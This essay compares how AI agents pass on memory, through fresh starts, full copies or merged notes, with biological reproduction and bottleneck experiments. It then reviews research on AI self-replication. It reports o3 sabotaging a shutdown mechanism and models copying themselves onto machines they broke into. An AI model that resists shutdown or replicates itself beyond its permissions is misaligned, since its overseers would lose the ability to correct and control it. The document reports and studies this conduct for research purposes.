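Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane (2021), in *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline*, object that these arguments leave out the mutations that arise as the number of copies grows back after a bottleneck. A mature human egg has about half a million copies of mitochondrial DNA. In their model, the number per cell falls to about 128 early in development and then recovers. If it falls further, recovery takes more rounds of copying, and each round can introduce new errors. Colnaghi and colleagues tested average bottlenecks of 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8 copies. At their standard mutation rate, tighter bottlenecks harmed individuals who had inherited mutations in 0.1 or 1 per cent of their copies and helped only those who had inherited them in 10 per cent, which is rare.

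An agent that starts fresh also has to relearn things its parent knew. The new bookshop agent must discover the invoice error again, and it may draw some wrong conclusions along the way. If relearning adds 4μ of error to the μ that each generation normally accumulates, every fresh agent ends its working life with 5μ. A full-state lineage gains only μ per generation, so it has less error until the fifth generation, when the two are equal. For a lineage that will last three generations, copying everything may be the better choice, provided the first parent was sound.

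In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, selective transfer rather than the bottleneck kept human mitochondria healthy, and it best accounted for the clinical data. In selective transfer, a developing egg receives mitochondria from its neighbouring cells, and working ones are more likely to get through than faulty ones. The equivalent for an agent is a partial handover in which somebody checks each note before it is passed on. In the model, this gives the invoice trick and the line about large orders different values of b, which neither a fresh start nor a full-state copy can do.

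## Arguments about where one agent ends and the next begins

All of these models assume that parents can be distinguished from offspring, because the fraction b compares the two and selection depends on which parents leave copies. Parent and offspring are easy to tell apart in pigs, but botanists have argued for decades about how to distinguish them in some plants, and copied software raises the same difficulty. If an agent moves to a new server with all its files, it is unclear whether it has reproduced or only moved. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists such questions as open, including which of two copies is the original, and ties them to accountability and trust.

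### Three measures of reproduction

Godfrey-Smith's three marks of reproduction in collectives are a bottleneck, a separate reproductive line and overall integration. Each comes in degrees, so Godfrey-Smith scores it at zero, a half or one and places organisms in a cube according to their scores. Humans score one on all three because they start from one cell, set aside a germ line (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) early in life, and have parts that depend heavily on one another. An oak differs from humans mainly in its weak germ line. An aspen that sends up new trunks from its roots also lacks the one-celled stage.

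| Case | Bottleneck | Separate reproductive line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One cell | Strong | High |
| Oak, from an acorn | One cell | Weak | High |
| Aspen, from a root | Partial narrowing | Weak | High |
| Buffalo herd that splits | None | None | Low |
| Fresh start | Zero width | Strong, if the parent cannot alter the stored files | Depends on the agent |
| Full-state copy | None | None | Depends on the agent |

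The last two rows fit the scheme loosely, because the only parts of an agent that reproduce, in a loose sense, are its notes and any helper agents it launches.

In a fresh start, the weights and seed prompt work like a germ line. The parent reads them at launch and doesn't change them, and the effects of its work stay in files that nobody copies. A full-state copy has no such division, because anything the parent writes can reach the next generation.

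A human germ line belongs to one person and picks up its own mutations, which is partly how families come to differ, whereas the stored weights and prompt belong to no particular agent. If every human grew from a copy of the same frozen embryo, nothing that happened to an individual would alter the reproductive line, but there would be no separate family lines.

OpenClaw's SOUL.md is closer to the oak. Godfrey-Smith points out that each branch of an oak makes its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation at the growing tip of one branch can pass into that branch's acorns and no others. An agent that edits its own SOUL.md likewise changes the file its owner will use to start the next agent, but not other owners' files.

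Some agents also launch subagents for single tasks. *Model Medicine* (2026) compares a main agent and its subagent to two types of cell with the same genome. Both run on the same weights, but only the main agent has lasting files and permission to change them, and the subagent's experience ends with its session. On this reading, launching a subagent is growth rather than reproduction. That seems right for a subagent that reports back and disappears, since it leaves no descendants. It's less convincing for one that keeps its own memory or launches lasting agents itself.

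Integration makes partial handovers harder, though it doesn't distinguish a fresh start from a full-state copy. The bookshop agent's note about double-counted delivery works with the script that reads invoices, and the script needs the wholesaler login to fetch them. A copy that inherits only the note has to rebuild the rest.

### Three full-state copies and three fresh starts

Suppose the bookshop agent has 400 notes when its owner opens six more shops. She makes three full-state copies and three fresh starts, and the parent keeps running. None of the seven agents can read another's files. Over the following months, each new agent writes 100 notes and deletes none.

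The full-state copies now have 500 notes each, 400 of them in common. Someone who found their files unlabelled could tell that they belonged together, because an agent from another family would share only the notes that any agent in this trade tends to write. If one of the three then made two full-state copies of itself, those two would share 500 notes with each other and with the agent that made them, but only 400 with the original agent and its other two copies. One can therefore work out from the notes how the family tree branches, but not which agent in a branch made the others. Godfrey-Smith points out that biologists can similarly use fast-mutating stretches of DNA to reconstruct which cells in a single body descend from which.

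The freshly started agents have 100 notes each, and they resemble one another no more than they resemble a fresh start at any similar shop with the same weights and prompt. Only a record kept outside the agents, such as a launch log, could show who started them.

The fresh starts may not even have a parent. Godfrey-Smith's informal account of reproduction requires particular earlier individuals to be the main cause of the new one, in contrast to cases where a new individual appears without definite parents. The three fresh starts would have been exactly the same if the owner had deleted the original agent the day before. If the original agent launches them itself, it has a larger role, but it still contributes only the decision. The case is different if it writes the seed prompt, because the prompt then carries something from it.

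Full-state copies have the opposite problem. Their lineage is clear, but it is hard to say when they began. Each copy has an unbroken record going back to the original agent's first day, and each treats the half-completed order as its own to finish. The parent has that order too, so nothing in the files identifies the original.

The copies can still be offspring even if none of them is the parent. Godfrey-Smith counts division as reproduction, and when a bacterium divides, neither half is the parent. The practical problem is that four agents may each complete the same order. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that a copy continues the original only if it has a traceable lineage and the authority to continue. Even if two copies have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, only the authorised one may resume as the sole successor. The bookshop owner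 could apply this rule by naming one agent to finish the order. That would stop the duplicate purchases, though the other three would still have the note about not asking.

If an owner moves an agent by copying everything to a new server and shutting down the old agent, there is one agent before and one after. Godfrey-Smith uses the same point to separate reproduction from metamorphosis, in which an animal may lose most of its cells but can never become two animals. He adds that without multiplication, a population can have differences in fitness only while it shrinks. An agent that restarts from a summary of its own history in the same shop doesn't multiply either. It has passed through something like a bottleneck and may have lost a good deal, but it has left no offspring for selection to favour.

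### One scattered individual, or many

An aspen grove can look like a thousand trees but have one root system. The botanist John Harper distinguished the ramet, which looks like a separate plant, from the genet, which is everything that grew from one fertilised seed. Such a grove is a thousand ramets and one genet, but these terms don't settle which should count as the individual in evolution.

There's a good argument for counting genets as individuals. An aspen's stems join underground instead of at a trunk like an oak's branches, but a difference in shape or visibility shouldn't change how many individuals there are. The runners that connect violets are thinner than roots and break easily, but new violets grow by the same process, so a patch of them should count as one plant too. In 1977, the biologist Daniel Janzen extended the argument to dandelions, some of which make seeds without fertilisation,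 each with the mother's genes. He concluded that all the dandelions descended from one fertilised seed are a single individual, in effect "a very large tree with no investment in trunk".

Janzen's picture of a dandelion clone as one scattered individual fits model weights at least as well as it fits dandelion genes, because copies of a weights file are exactly identical. On this view, all the agents running on one model would be parts of a single individual, which produces and discards them by the million.

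Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, show why the count matters in law. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and one of the many AIs involved then breaks into a neighbouring network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. The paper proposes to count as one agent any collection of AI processes that acts together to pursue a coherent set of aims. Copies with identical weights can fail this test. For example, two copies of the bookshop agent, each told to keep its own shop's shelves full, will compete for the wholesaler's last box of a bestseller.

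Whether instances count as one agent or many may also affect how they respond to being switched off. Arbel and colleagues reason that if all instances of a model share one set of goals, ending a conversation is no loss to the agent, since other instances can still pursue those goals. If each conversation is an agent with its own goals, a promise to preserve the weights would do little to make it accept shutdown. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the machine held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is thin, since the added sentence raises the stakes in general and leaves unclear whether "copy" means the weights or the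 running session. Hao and Ho found that fine-tuning changed what a model chose to preserve, which suggests that the answer could also vary from one model to another.

Godfrey-Smith rejects Janzen's way of counting individuals for evolutionary purposes, mainly because of bacteria. Bacteria usually reproduce by dividing, and the two halves have nearly the same genes. If a new individual must be genetically new, most bacterial division is only growth. But if two strains share a dish with a toxin that only one can withstand, that strain will take over. This is a clear case of natural selection, yet by Janzen's criterion nothing in the dish has reproduced.

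A defender of Janzen could reply that the dish contains two scattered individuals, one of which has outgrown the other. But "growth" would then have to play the whole role of reproduction in evolutionary theory, including passing on differences that arise along the way. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (Clarke 2013) illustrates the problem with ignoring those differences. Aphids reproduce without sex all summer, and Janzen counts the resulting clone as one individual. Suppose that every insect in the clone has one version of a gene in spring, but by autumn selection among the insects has left 80 per cent with a mutant version and 20 per cent with the original. A biologist who counts clones will wrongly expect most of next year's aphids to have the original version.

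Aphids can even evolve in this way without any change in their own genes. Bacteria called *Buchnera* live inside them, affect how many young they produce, and pass from mother to young. Two aphids with identical genes can therefore carry different *Buchnera*, and their descendants inherit the difference. Similarly, agents with the same weights can differ in runtime state that their copies inherit.

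Suppose a hundred agents with the same weights and prompt all ask before placing large orders. Over a year, some stop asking, and owners who like quick service copy those agents with all their state, until eighty of every hundred agents don't ask. Someone who follows Janzen in counting the hundred as one individual might test it by launching the weights with the standard prompt, and would find an agent that asks. That result holds for the next generation only if it consists of fresh starts, so Janzen's way of counting is misleading when agents inherit runtime state, though harmless when they always restart from the weights.

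### Whether an individual needs a bottleneck

Richard Dawkins once suspected that organisms are defined by beginning and ending with a single-celled bottleneck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* calls this suspicion hyperbolic. Clarke explains the idea's appeal and its flaws.

Clarke argues that biologists have mistaken several ways of limiting selection within an organism for the end itself. A bottleneck matters because it makes the cells of a body nearly identical, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. A germ line also limits selection within the body, since a mutant skin cell can multiply without being passed on to offspring. Programmed cell death and worker bees' policing of one another have the same effect. Clarke calls all of these policing mechanisms and holds that an organism needs some such mechanism but no particular one.

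Policing alone doesn't make something a biological individual. A muscle cell polices its parts well, but biologists don't need to count muscle cells to follow human evolution. Clarke therefore adds demarcation mechanisms, which increase or maintain the ability of whole objects to undergo selection against one another. Sex is one because it makes organisms differ, and a cell wall is another because it keeps those differences from mixing. On this definition, a biological individual has mechanisms of both kinds, and can have them to a greater or lesser degree.

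A human egg makes the child's cells uniform and also carries the differences that set one family apart from another. Starting an AI agent fresh stops any note that was spreading through its parent's memory at the expense of more useful ones, but it also removes whatever made the parent different from other agents. An agent started fresh from a standard prompt therefore resembles a muscle cell, orderly inside but with nothing of its own to pass on. To follow evolution among such agents, one would count models and prompts rather than individual agents.

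Full-state copying provides differences between agents but no policing, so a self-preserving note can last as long as the lineage. Another mechanism has to do the policing, perhaps a program that deletes notes whose only effect is to preserve themselves. If Clarke is right, an agent that passes on its whole memory through such a filter is more of an individual than one that passes through the narrowest possible bottleneck.

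Most of these mechanisms would lie outside the agent, in storage permissions, copying scripts and the owner's habits. Clarke leaves open whether external mechanisms count, but suggests that they may be enough, especially early in an evolutionary transition, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable.

Sterner (2015), in *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, thinks Clarke's definition is too abstract to be much use. Biologists have no ready-made method for measuring a population's capacity for selection, but they can look for a one-celled stage or a germ line. He also objects that the definition puts no emphasis on how mechanisms interact. This second criticism applies easily to agents, since locking SOUL.md does little good if the owner copies MEMORY.md in full. The first is harder to apply. An owner can check in a minute which files a script copies, whereas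 measuring b takes an experiment like the shop swap. But the quick check misses anything the parent has trained into its weights, so the visible property is a less reliable guide in agents than in animals. Sterner prefers Godfrey-Smith's account but says it doesn't explain why its three properties are the ones that matter.

Griesemer defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity", where a propagule is a piece of the parent that grows into the offspring. This definition does not require a bottleneck. Its requirement of material overlap already excludes retroviruses, and it looks just as arbitrary for agents. An owner could make one full-state copy over the network and another by moving a mirrored disk from the parent's machine to a new one. The two copies would behave identically and spread equally well, but only the second would contain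 any of the parent's matter.

Griesemer's requirement of development means that new organisms have to change before they can reproduce. Read strictly, this excludes every agent, because anyone can copy an agent in its first second. Godfrey-Smith objects that it would also be a stretch to say that viruses develop. Still, a fresh start does go through something like development, since it spends weeks learning the suppliers before any owner would want more agents like it, while a full-state copy starts with that knowledge. Readers who share Griesemer's intuitions will find the fresh start the better example of reproduction, while those who care mainly about heritable variation will prefer the full-state copy.

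Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015), in *Rethinking evolutionary individuality*, use biofilms to argue that evolutionary individuals need not reproduce through a bottleneck. Biofilms are the communities of bacteria that coat teeth, catheters and river stones. Most contain several species, and dental plaque has hundreds. A new biofilm usually forms when cells from many older ones settle together, so it may have dozens of parents and no narrow stage. Yet its members divide up the work, signal to one another, and resist antibiotics better than the same bacteria alone. Ereshefsky and Pedroso conclude that biofilms are good candidates for evolutionary individuals, and that other processes can do what bottlenecks do. An antibiotic that kills most of a biofilm leaves the survivors more closely related. Bacteria also pass genes directly to their neighbours, so a useful new gene can spread through the whole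 community without a return to a single cell. One study found that the rate of this gene transfer was a thousand times higher in biofilms than among free-floating cells.

Ereshefsky and Pedroso's argument is weakest on inheritance, which they support mainly with traits that recur across biofilms and the bacterial genes behind those traits. The traits could recur simply because the same species, settling on the same kind of surface, will build similar biofilms whichever ones they came from. Heritable variation would require a biofilm to resemble its own parents more than it resembles other biofilms, and with dozens of parents contributing equally, its resemblance to any one of them is likely to be slight. Ereshefsky and Pedroso accept the standard this implies, since they require enough fidelity for selection to work. There may be ways to meet it without a bottleneck, but pooling cells from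 many parents makes it harder.

In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto questions the assumption, common to most of this debate, that something must be an individual before selection can act on it. If that assumption is wrong, a loose group of agents with a shared memory could evolve as a group even if nobody could say where one member ends and the next begins.

### Copies that merge their memories

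Agents can exchange memories as easily as bacteria exchange genes. Suppose the owner merges the files of her three full-state copies so that they can learn from one another. The copies had 400 notes in common and 100 each of their own, so each now continues with the same 700 notes, and their family tree can no longer be read from those notes. Labels could still trace each note's single line of descent, but the agents no longer have separate ancestries, because each one now has a line of descent from every source of its notes.

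Marmosets show that this needn't make the agents themselves hard to count. Marmoset twins usually exchange cells in the womb, so both are born with a mixture of two sets of genes, though there are still two animals. Godfrey-Smith has no doubt that the mother has reproduced, and is puzzled only about what she has produced. Two bookshop agents that swap notes are also still two agents, each with its own shop and orders, but agents and histories no longer match one to one.

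That loss matters for selection because merging reverses the effect of a bottleneck, moving variation between agents into each agent's memory. If the three shops pool their notes every week, the owner who wants to copy the best of the three is choosing among near-duplicates, and a good week in one shop gives little evidence about which notes to keep.

Godfrey-Smith remarks that sex makes reproduction clear, because a child can't simply be the continuation of both its parents. By the same reasoning, merging the memories of two unrelated shops' agents may produce an agent that is more plainly new than a full-state copy of either. By contrast, merging three recent copies of one agent looks more like putting the original back together.

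Clarke describes *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea creature that grows in colonies over rocks. When two colonies meet, they either join their blood vessels or build a wall of scar tissue between them, probably to keep out cheats that would take more than their share of the offspring. The equivalent for agents is a rule about whose notes they accept. Without one, a note such as "owner happy with large orders, no need to ask" can spread from a shop where it was briefly true to shops where it was never true.

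If the agent in the third shop then spends £2,000 because of that note, it's hard to say which agent is at fault. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* predicts that agents running in several places at once will need explicit policies for reconciling their memories and assigning responsibility. Arbel and colleagues would set the boundary by law. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, which holds money and computing power and acts only through a digital certificate. The AIs managing a corporation would have good reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, because corporations that chose badly would run out of money. Copies could then split and merge inside the corporation without the courts having to count them.

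In Clarke's terms, the corporation would supply policing through its audits and demarcation through its property. Nobody has tried this, and the case for it rests on incentives. The managers would also have to recognise which AIs share their goals, and Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. A full-state copy of a trusted agent would be especially hard to turn away, because it would know everything the original knew and answer every question as the original would. The note about large orders might not become relevant until Christmas.

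## Experiments on bottlenecks in living organisms

Biologists have tested these ideas on amoebae, fungi, bacteria and viruses, which reproduce fast enough for researchers to follow hundreds of generations. Many also survive freezing, so descendants can compete against their thawed ancestors at the end of an experiment. Most of the experiments concern cheats, cells that benefit from living in a group without contributing their share. The main question is whether founding each group from a single cell keeps cheats rare. The virus experiments also test whether repeated narrow bottlenecks are harmful in themselves.

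### Amoebae that lose the ability to build

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When the food runs out, thousands of cells crawl together and form a fruiting body. About 20 per cent of them die to make a stalk, and the rest become spores at the top. A lineage that puts fewer of its cells into the stalk leaves more spores, as long as other lineages still build the stalk.

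Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient*, lowered relatedness, the degree to which cells in a group share genes through common descent. They started 24 lines from one clone. In every round they spread a million thoroughly mixed spores on a plate, let the amoebae feed and form fruiting bodies, and collected the new spores. Because of the mixing, a new mutant would usually have neighbours it could exploit. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor after 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body by themselves, and in the worst line 69 per cent couldn't. These clones could make spores only by joining amoebae that still built stalks.

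For the opposite condition, the team took 90 lines through 70 single-cell bottlenecks each, growing each new colony from one amoeba picked at random from the last. ScienceBlog's *Cheating cells are destined to fail* reports a total of about 90,000 cell divisions. Some of these lines could cheat their ancestor, but none had lost the ability to fruit, so mutants unable to fruit probably arise less than once in 30,000 divisions. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, the team calculated that a group grown from one cell could go through 100 generations or more before cheats undermined it, which is more than the roughly 60 needed to produce a colony with the mass of a blue whale.

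The two halves of this study are not a matched comparison. The mixed lines evolved under strong selection, but the single-cell lines never formed fruiting bodies during the experiment, so cheating neither helped nor harmed them. The single-cell lines show that destructive mutants are rare. The claim that a bottleneck would stop such mutants from spreading rests on a calculation, though observations in the wild agree with it. Amoebae in wild fruiting bodies are closely related, and the researchers found no non-fruiting cheats among more than 2,000 wild clones.

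Other amoeba experiments did compare the two conditions, with mixed results. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity*, cheating mutants spread at low relatedness but not at high relatedness. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* followed strains that each began as an eighth of the population. Which strains did best also depended on relatedness, but for reasons other than cheating.

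Walker and colleagues later sequenced the DNA of the 24 mixed lines and found 38 single-letter changes in 29 genes. Every gene had one such change except *grlG*, which had ten, along with five larger alterations. The lines had been separate since the start, so they did not inherit this damage from one another. The same genome was damaged in the same gene under the same conditions, which is recurrence in the sense used for agents. When the researchers prevented amoebae from reaching the multicellular stage, non-fruiting mutants hardly increased, so their advantage probably comes from cheating within the group.

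### A fungus with and without fusion

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, ran a closer comparison on the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its threads can fuse with those of neighbouring colonies, letting nuclei move through the shared network. They started eight lines from an ordinary strain that fuses freely and eight from a mutant that cannot fuse. At each transfer they spread 1 per cent of the spores over fresh medium, densely enough that the young colonies touched. They made 31 transfers, or about 205 generations.

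The lines that could not fuse produced as many spores at the end as at the beginning. Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, by an average of threefold. Each of these eight lines contained a type that yielded few spores when grown alone. Most of these types increased in frequency when mixed with the ancestor at a ratio of one to nine, mainly by reducing the ancestor's yield.

Because the two treatments used different strains, something other than fusion might have caused the difference. Bastiaans and colleagues therefore mixed two of the cheats with a strain that could not fuse with them, and the cheats' advantage disappeared. The other strain still did not outcompete them, even though one cheat made about 64 times fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone and the other about 7 times fewer. The cheats may have fed on the contents of dying cells or on enzymes that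 their neighbours released.

Every colony in both treatments started from a single-celled spore, so the bottleneck was the same width, but fusion undid its effect within hours. A new agent that joins a shared memory soon after starting is much like a fusing spore.

Low-yield types were also present in three of the eight lines that couldn't fuse, making up 4, 12 and 48 per cent of colonies. After ten more transfers, these shares had risen to 10, 28 and 53 per cent. Bastiaans and colleagues did not test whether these types cheat. In the fusing lines, cheats took over one line completely and became more common in another, but their share fell in the other six. In one line that the researchers examined closely, cheats had an advantage only while they were rare.

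### Bacteria that reproduce through their cheats

Both of those studies treat cheats as a threat. Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Ben Kerr and Paul Rainey asked in 2014 whether a group could make use of them. Rose (2014) describes the experiment in detail in *The Evolution of Multicellularity*. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* quickly uses up the oxygen in a tube of still broth. Mutants that overproduce a glue then stick together as a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Within the mat, further mutants stop making glue but still benefit from the mat, which eventually weakens and sinks.

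The researchers compared two life cycles. In both, a mat grew for six days and the next mat started from a single gluey colony. In the purging cycle, the researchers kept only the gluey cells after six days and grew them for three more days. In the other cycle, they kept only the loose cheats, which had to produce gluey mutants within three days, so a mat that made no cheats had no offspring. Each treatment had 15 populations of eight mats and ran for ten generations. When a mat failed, a surviving mat from the same population replaced it.

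Purging achieved its aim, in that the evolved mats contained more gluey cells and fewer cheats and left more offspring mats. But the mats improved because their individual cells did better. The evolved lines also produced fewer new cell types, perhaps because their mutation rate had fallen, and Rose warns that this limits what they can evolve next.

When cheats served as the dispersal stage, the mats also left more offspring, although each mat contained fewer cells than the ancestral mats. The lines had become better at switching between the two cell types. In a further test, the two fittest ancestral lines died out after two cycles, while the two fittest evolved lines had completed five when the researchers ended the test. In a later experiment by Rainey's group, selection among lineages took this switching much further, producing a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than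 in the original bacteria, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*.

Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, added a third treatment. It was the same as the cycle with cheats, except that the researchers pooled the loose cells from all surviving mats in a population before the three-day stage.

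| Life cycle | Cells kept after six days | Offspring mats | Cells per mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purging | Gluey cells, each mat separate | More | More |
| Cheats as dispersers | Loose cells, each mat separate | More | Fewer |
| Cheats as dispersers, pooled | Loose cells from all mats together | No significant change | More |

Each mat in all three treatments grew from a single gluey colony, yet the pooled lines lost the gain. Rose and colleagues propose that a mat with an early excess of loose cells would dominate the pool and so found most of the next generation. The mats would then become alike, leaving little variation for selection to act on. They inferred this from how the mats looked and did not measure it.

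These results complicate the view that purging is always best, because whether a cell is a cheat depends on the life cycle. Loose cells destroy a mat in one treatment and are its only means of reproduction in another. Veit (2019), in *Evolution of multicellularity*, goes further and calls cheats the "key" to multicellular life rather than a problem for it, though he describes the account as a "how-possibly explanation". That caution seems right, because the experimenters designed a cycle in which mats without cheats died, and they never competed mats that purged cheats against mats that used them. The cells' apparent sacrifice also depends on counting them at day six. Over many cycles, a cell in a mat that reproduces leaves more descendants than a cell in a crowded mat that doesn't.

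The gain depended on selection between lineages. In a preliminary run, the researchers put 120 mats through the cycle with cheats but did not let surviving lineages replace failed ones, and every lineage was extinct by the sixth generation.

### Damage from repeated bottlenecks

*Fitness of RNA virus decreased by Muller's ratchet* (Chao, 1990) reports an experiment on φ6, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, which mutates quickly. A virus particle on a layer of bacteria produces a clear spot full of its descendants. Chao started each new round from a single spot, so the whole population repeatedly shrank to one particle, which removed almost all selection. Fitness fell across 20 lineages, as Muller's ratchet predicts.

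This is nearly the procedure that left all 90 amoeba lines able to fruit. The outcomes differ partly because the amoebae mutate much more slowly, and partly because the amoeba experiment tested one ability, while Chao measured overall fitness. An amoeba line could have become weaker in many ways and still passed the fruiting test.

The damage doesn't always continue. Novella (2016), in a lecture on virus evolution, reports that researchers have repeated the experiment with many viruses and consistently found similar results, but that over long periods some lines go extinct while others level off. Later mutations can compensate for earlier ones, and the harm from a new mutation can depend on those already present. Novella adds that a fitter population loses fitness even through a wider bottleneck, so a fitter lineage has more to lose from bottlenecks than a less fit one.

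### Marks that mammals erase

Mammals combine a single-cell bottleneck with a partial clean-up of the chemical marks on their DNA. The best-studied marks are methyl groups, whose pattern changes with age and circumstances. Most of them disappear in the first days after fertilisation. The cells that will become eggs or sperm later remove them again and add a new set. Imprinted genes, which are active only on the copy from the mother or only on the copy from the father, keep their methyl groups through the first erasure but not the second. Some old virus-like sequences resist both. In one strain of mice, such a sequence sits beside a coat-colour gene, and genetically identical animals range from yellow to brown. Brown mothers have more brown pups than yellow mothers do, so some trace of the mother's state is inherited, though the methyl groups may not carry it. In the model's terms, b is close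 to zero for most marks and higher for a few. A fresh start of an agent can be more thorough because it uses a stored original, while mammals have to clean a used copy.

### What carries over to agents

The experiments on amoebae, fungi, bacteria and viruses varied the number of founders or whether their descendants mixed, but not how much each founder carried. An amoeba that founds a colony brings its whole genome, including every mutation its ancestors acquired, so b is 1 for its genes. Its closest counterpart is a full-state copy of one agent, and the mixed spores and fusing colonies correspond to agents that merge their memories. The evidence therefore supports keeping lineages separate more directly than it supports restarting from weights. The erasure of DNA marks is a closer parallel to a fresh start, but it shows how a reset works, not whether lineages do better with one.

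The parallel between cells and memory entries is also weaker because memory entries rarely reproduce. A mutant amoeba matters because its descendants can make up most of the group after enough rounds. If the bookshop agent has 400 notes and one is bad, it will usually still have one bad note a month later. The agent may delete notes when it tidies its files, but this doesn't copy the ones that remain. A single agent's memory therefore has little of the within-group competition that a single-cell bottleneck suppresses. A bad note does its damage when the agent reads it, and one copy is enough to change every large order.

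The parallel is stronger when agents copy entries, as in a shared library that many agents read and rewrite, or a memory that one agent repeatedly summarises. A note that tends to survive summarising can spread much as a cheat spreads through a fused fungus.

The amoebae's margin of safety doesn't apply to AI agents, because it depends on destructive mutants arising at random and less than once in 30,000 divisions. An agent writes notes every day in response to events, so harmful notes need not be rare, and one busy Christmas could lead agents in many shops to write the same bad note at once.

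Chao's result matters for agents mainly where each one rewrites the seed prompt for its successor. Keeping several lineages and replacing the failures, as the *Pseudomonas* researchers did, would then restore some selection, but only if the owner judges agents by the right measure. Suppose one agent spends an hour a day writing clear notes on the suppliers and so fills fewer orders than the others. An owner who copies whichever agent fills the most orders would eliminate it, even though its notes would help a successor most.

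The experimental methods also apply to AI agents. Bastiaans and colleagues grew each evolved type alone as well as in a mixture, and the cheats' low yield was visible only when they grew alone. An agent that depends on other agents' notes may likewise look competent until someone runs it without the shared folder. Its owner can compare it with its ancestor at any time by running the original weights and seed prompt on the same orders.

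## Experiments with language models that reproduce

The experiments on organisms varied how many founders started a group, but every founder brought its whole genome. With language models, an experimenter can also vary what a founder brings, from all of a parent's weights down to a page of text from which the offspring must train its own weights. Most research on AI self-replication has been about the more basic question of whether an agent can start a running copy of itself without help.

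### Exact copies of the weights

In the 2024 paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues told agents running on two open models of about 70 billion parameters to replicate themselves. The agents started a separate running copy in five of ten trials with one model and nine of ten with the other. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from April 2025, tests the separate skills that replication would need. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025.

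*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. Later tests provide stronger evidence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model produced a chain of three copies, each started by the one before, on machines it had broken into. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger language models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

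Each copy in Air and colleagues' chain received the weights, the agent software and the original prompt, and Pan and colleagues' agents copied their weights and code. The copies inherited nothing their parents had learned while running, so each one started fresh.

Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, asked whether language models could evolve. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a model might reproduce by what the offspring inherits, where variation comes from and what resources a copy requires. The last column of the table adds the closest equivalent among agents, though the parallels are loose.

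| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Nearest case among agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | The weights | None | Copying a file | Fresh start |
| Copy with mutated weights | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes during copying | Copying a file | None |
| Training from a short text | The text | Slips as the parent writes the text | Training a tiny model | Each agent rewrites the seed prompt for the next |
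| Teaching | The text and some of the parent's knowledge | Slips as the parent writes | Days on one processor | A new model trained on an agent's output |
| Copying, then fine-tuning | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | One round of fine-tuning | An agent that retrains itself on its own records |

Hintze did not repeat the exact copying that Pan and colleagues had already demonstrated. Exact copies don't vary, so they can't evolve. A hundred fresh starts from one prompt likewise give their owners no differences to select from.

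### Copies that mutate their own weights

In the second mode, the offspring inherits its parent's weights with small random changes. Each model has only 10,761 weights. When it runs, it writes a text of about 2,000 characters containing instructions for making the next copy and a table of moves for a simple game. The offspring doesn't inherit this text and has to write its own, so any damage to the weights is passed on in full.

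In the game, blocks fall towards a player that has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The player has a blind spot and can't tell the two sizes apart in a single look, so to play well it must remember what it has already seen. Hintze scored each model on 80 falling blocks. The ancestor handled 40 correctly, and each further success made a model 20 per cent more likely to become a parent.

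Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a copy had about one altered weight on average, and at the lowest, about one copy in thirty had any altered weights. Among models that could still reproduce, accuracy rose from 50 per cent to an average of 57 to 60 per cent and then stalled. Meanwhile, the share of models able to reproduce fell, and it fell fastest at the highest mutation rate, where most populations died out.

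Much of this happens because about 70 per cent of the text is copying instructions, so a mutation that changes the text usually damages them, and only a few mutations improve play. Hintze compares the outcome to the mutational meltdown of small asexual populations, which is closely related to Muller's ratchet. In terms of the transmission model, b was 1, and selection could not remove errors as fast as they arose.

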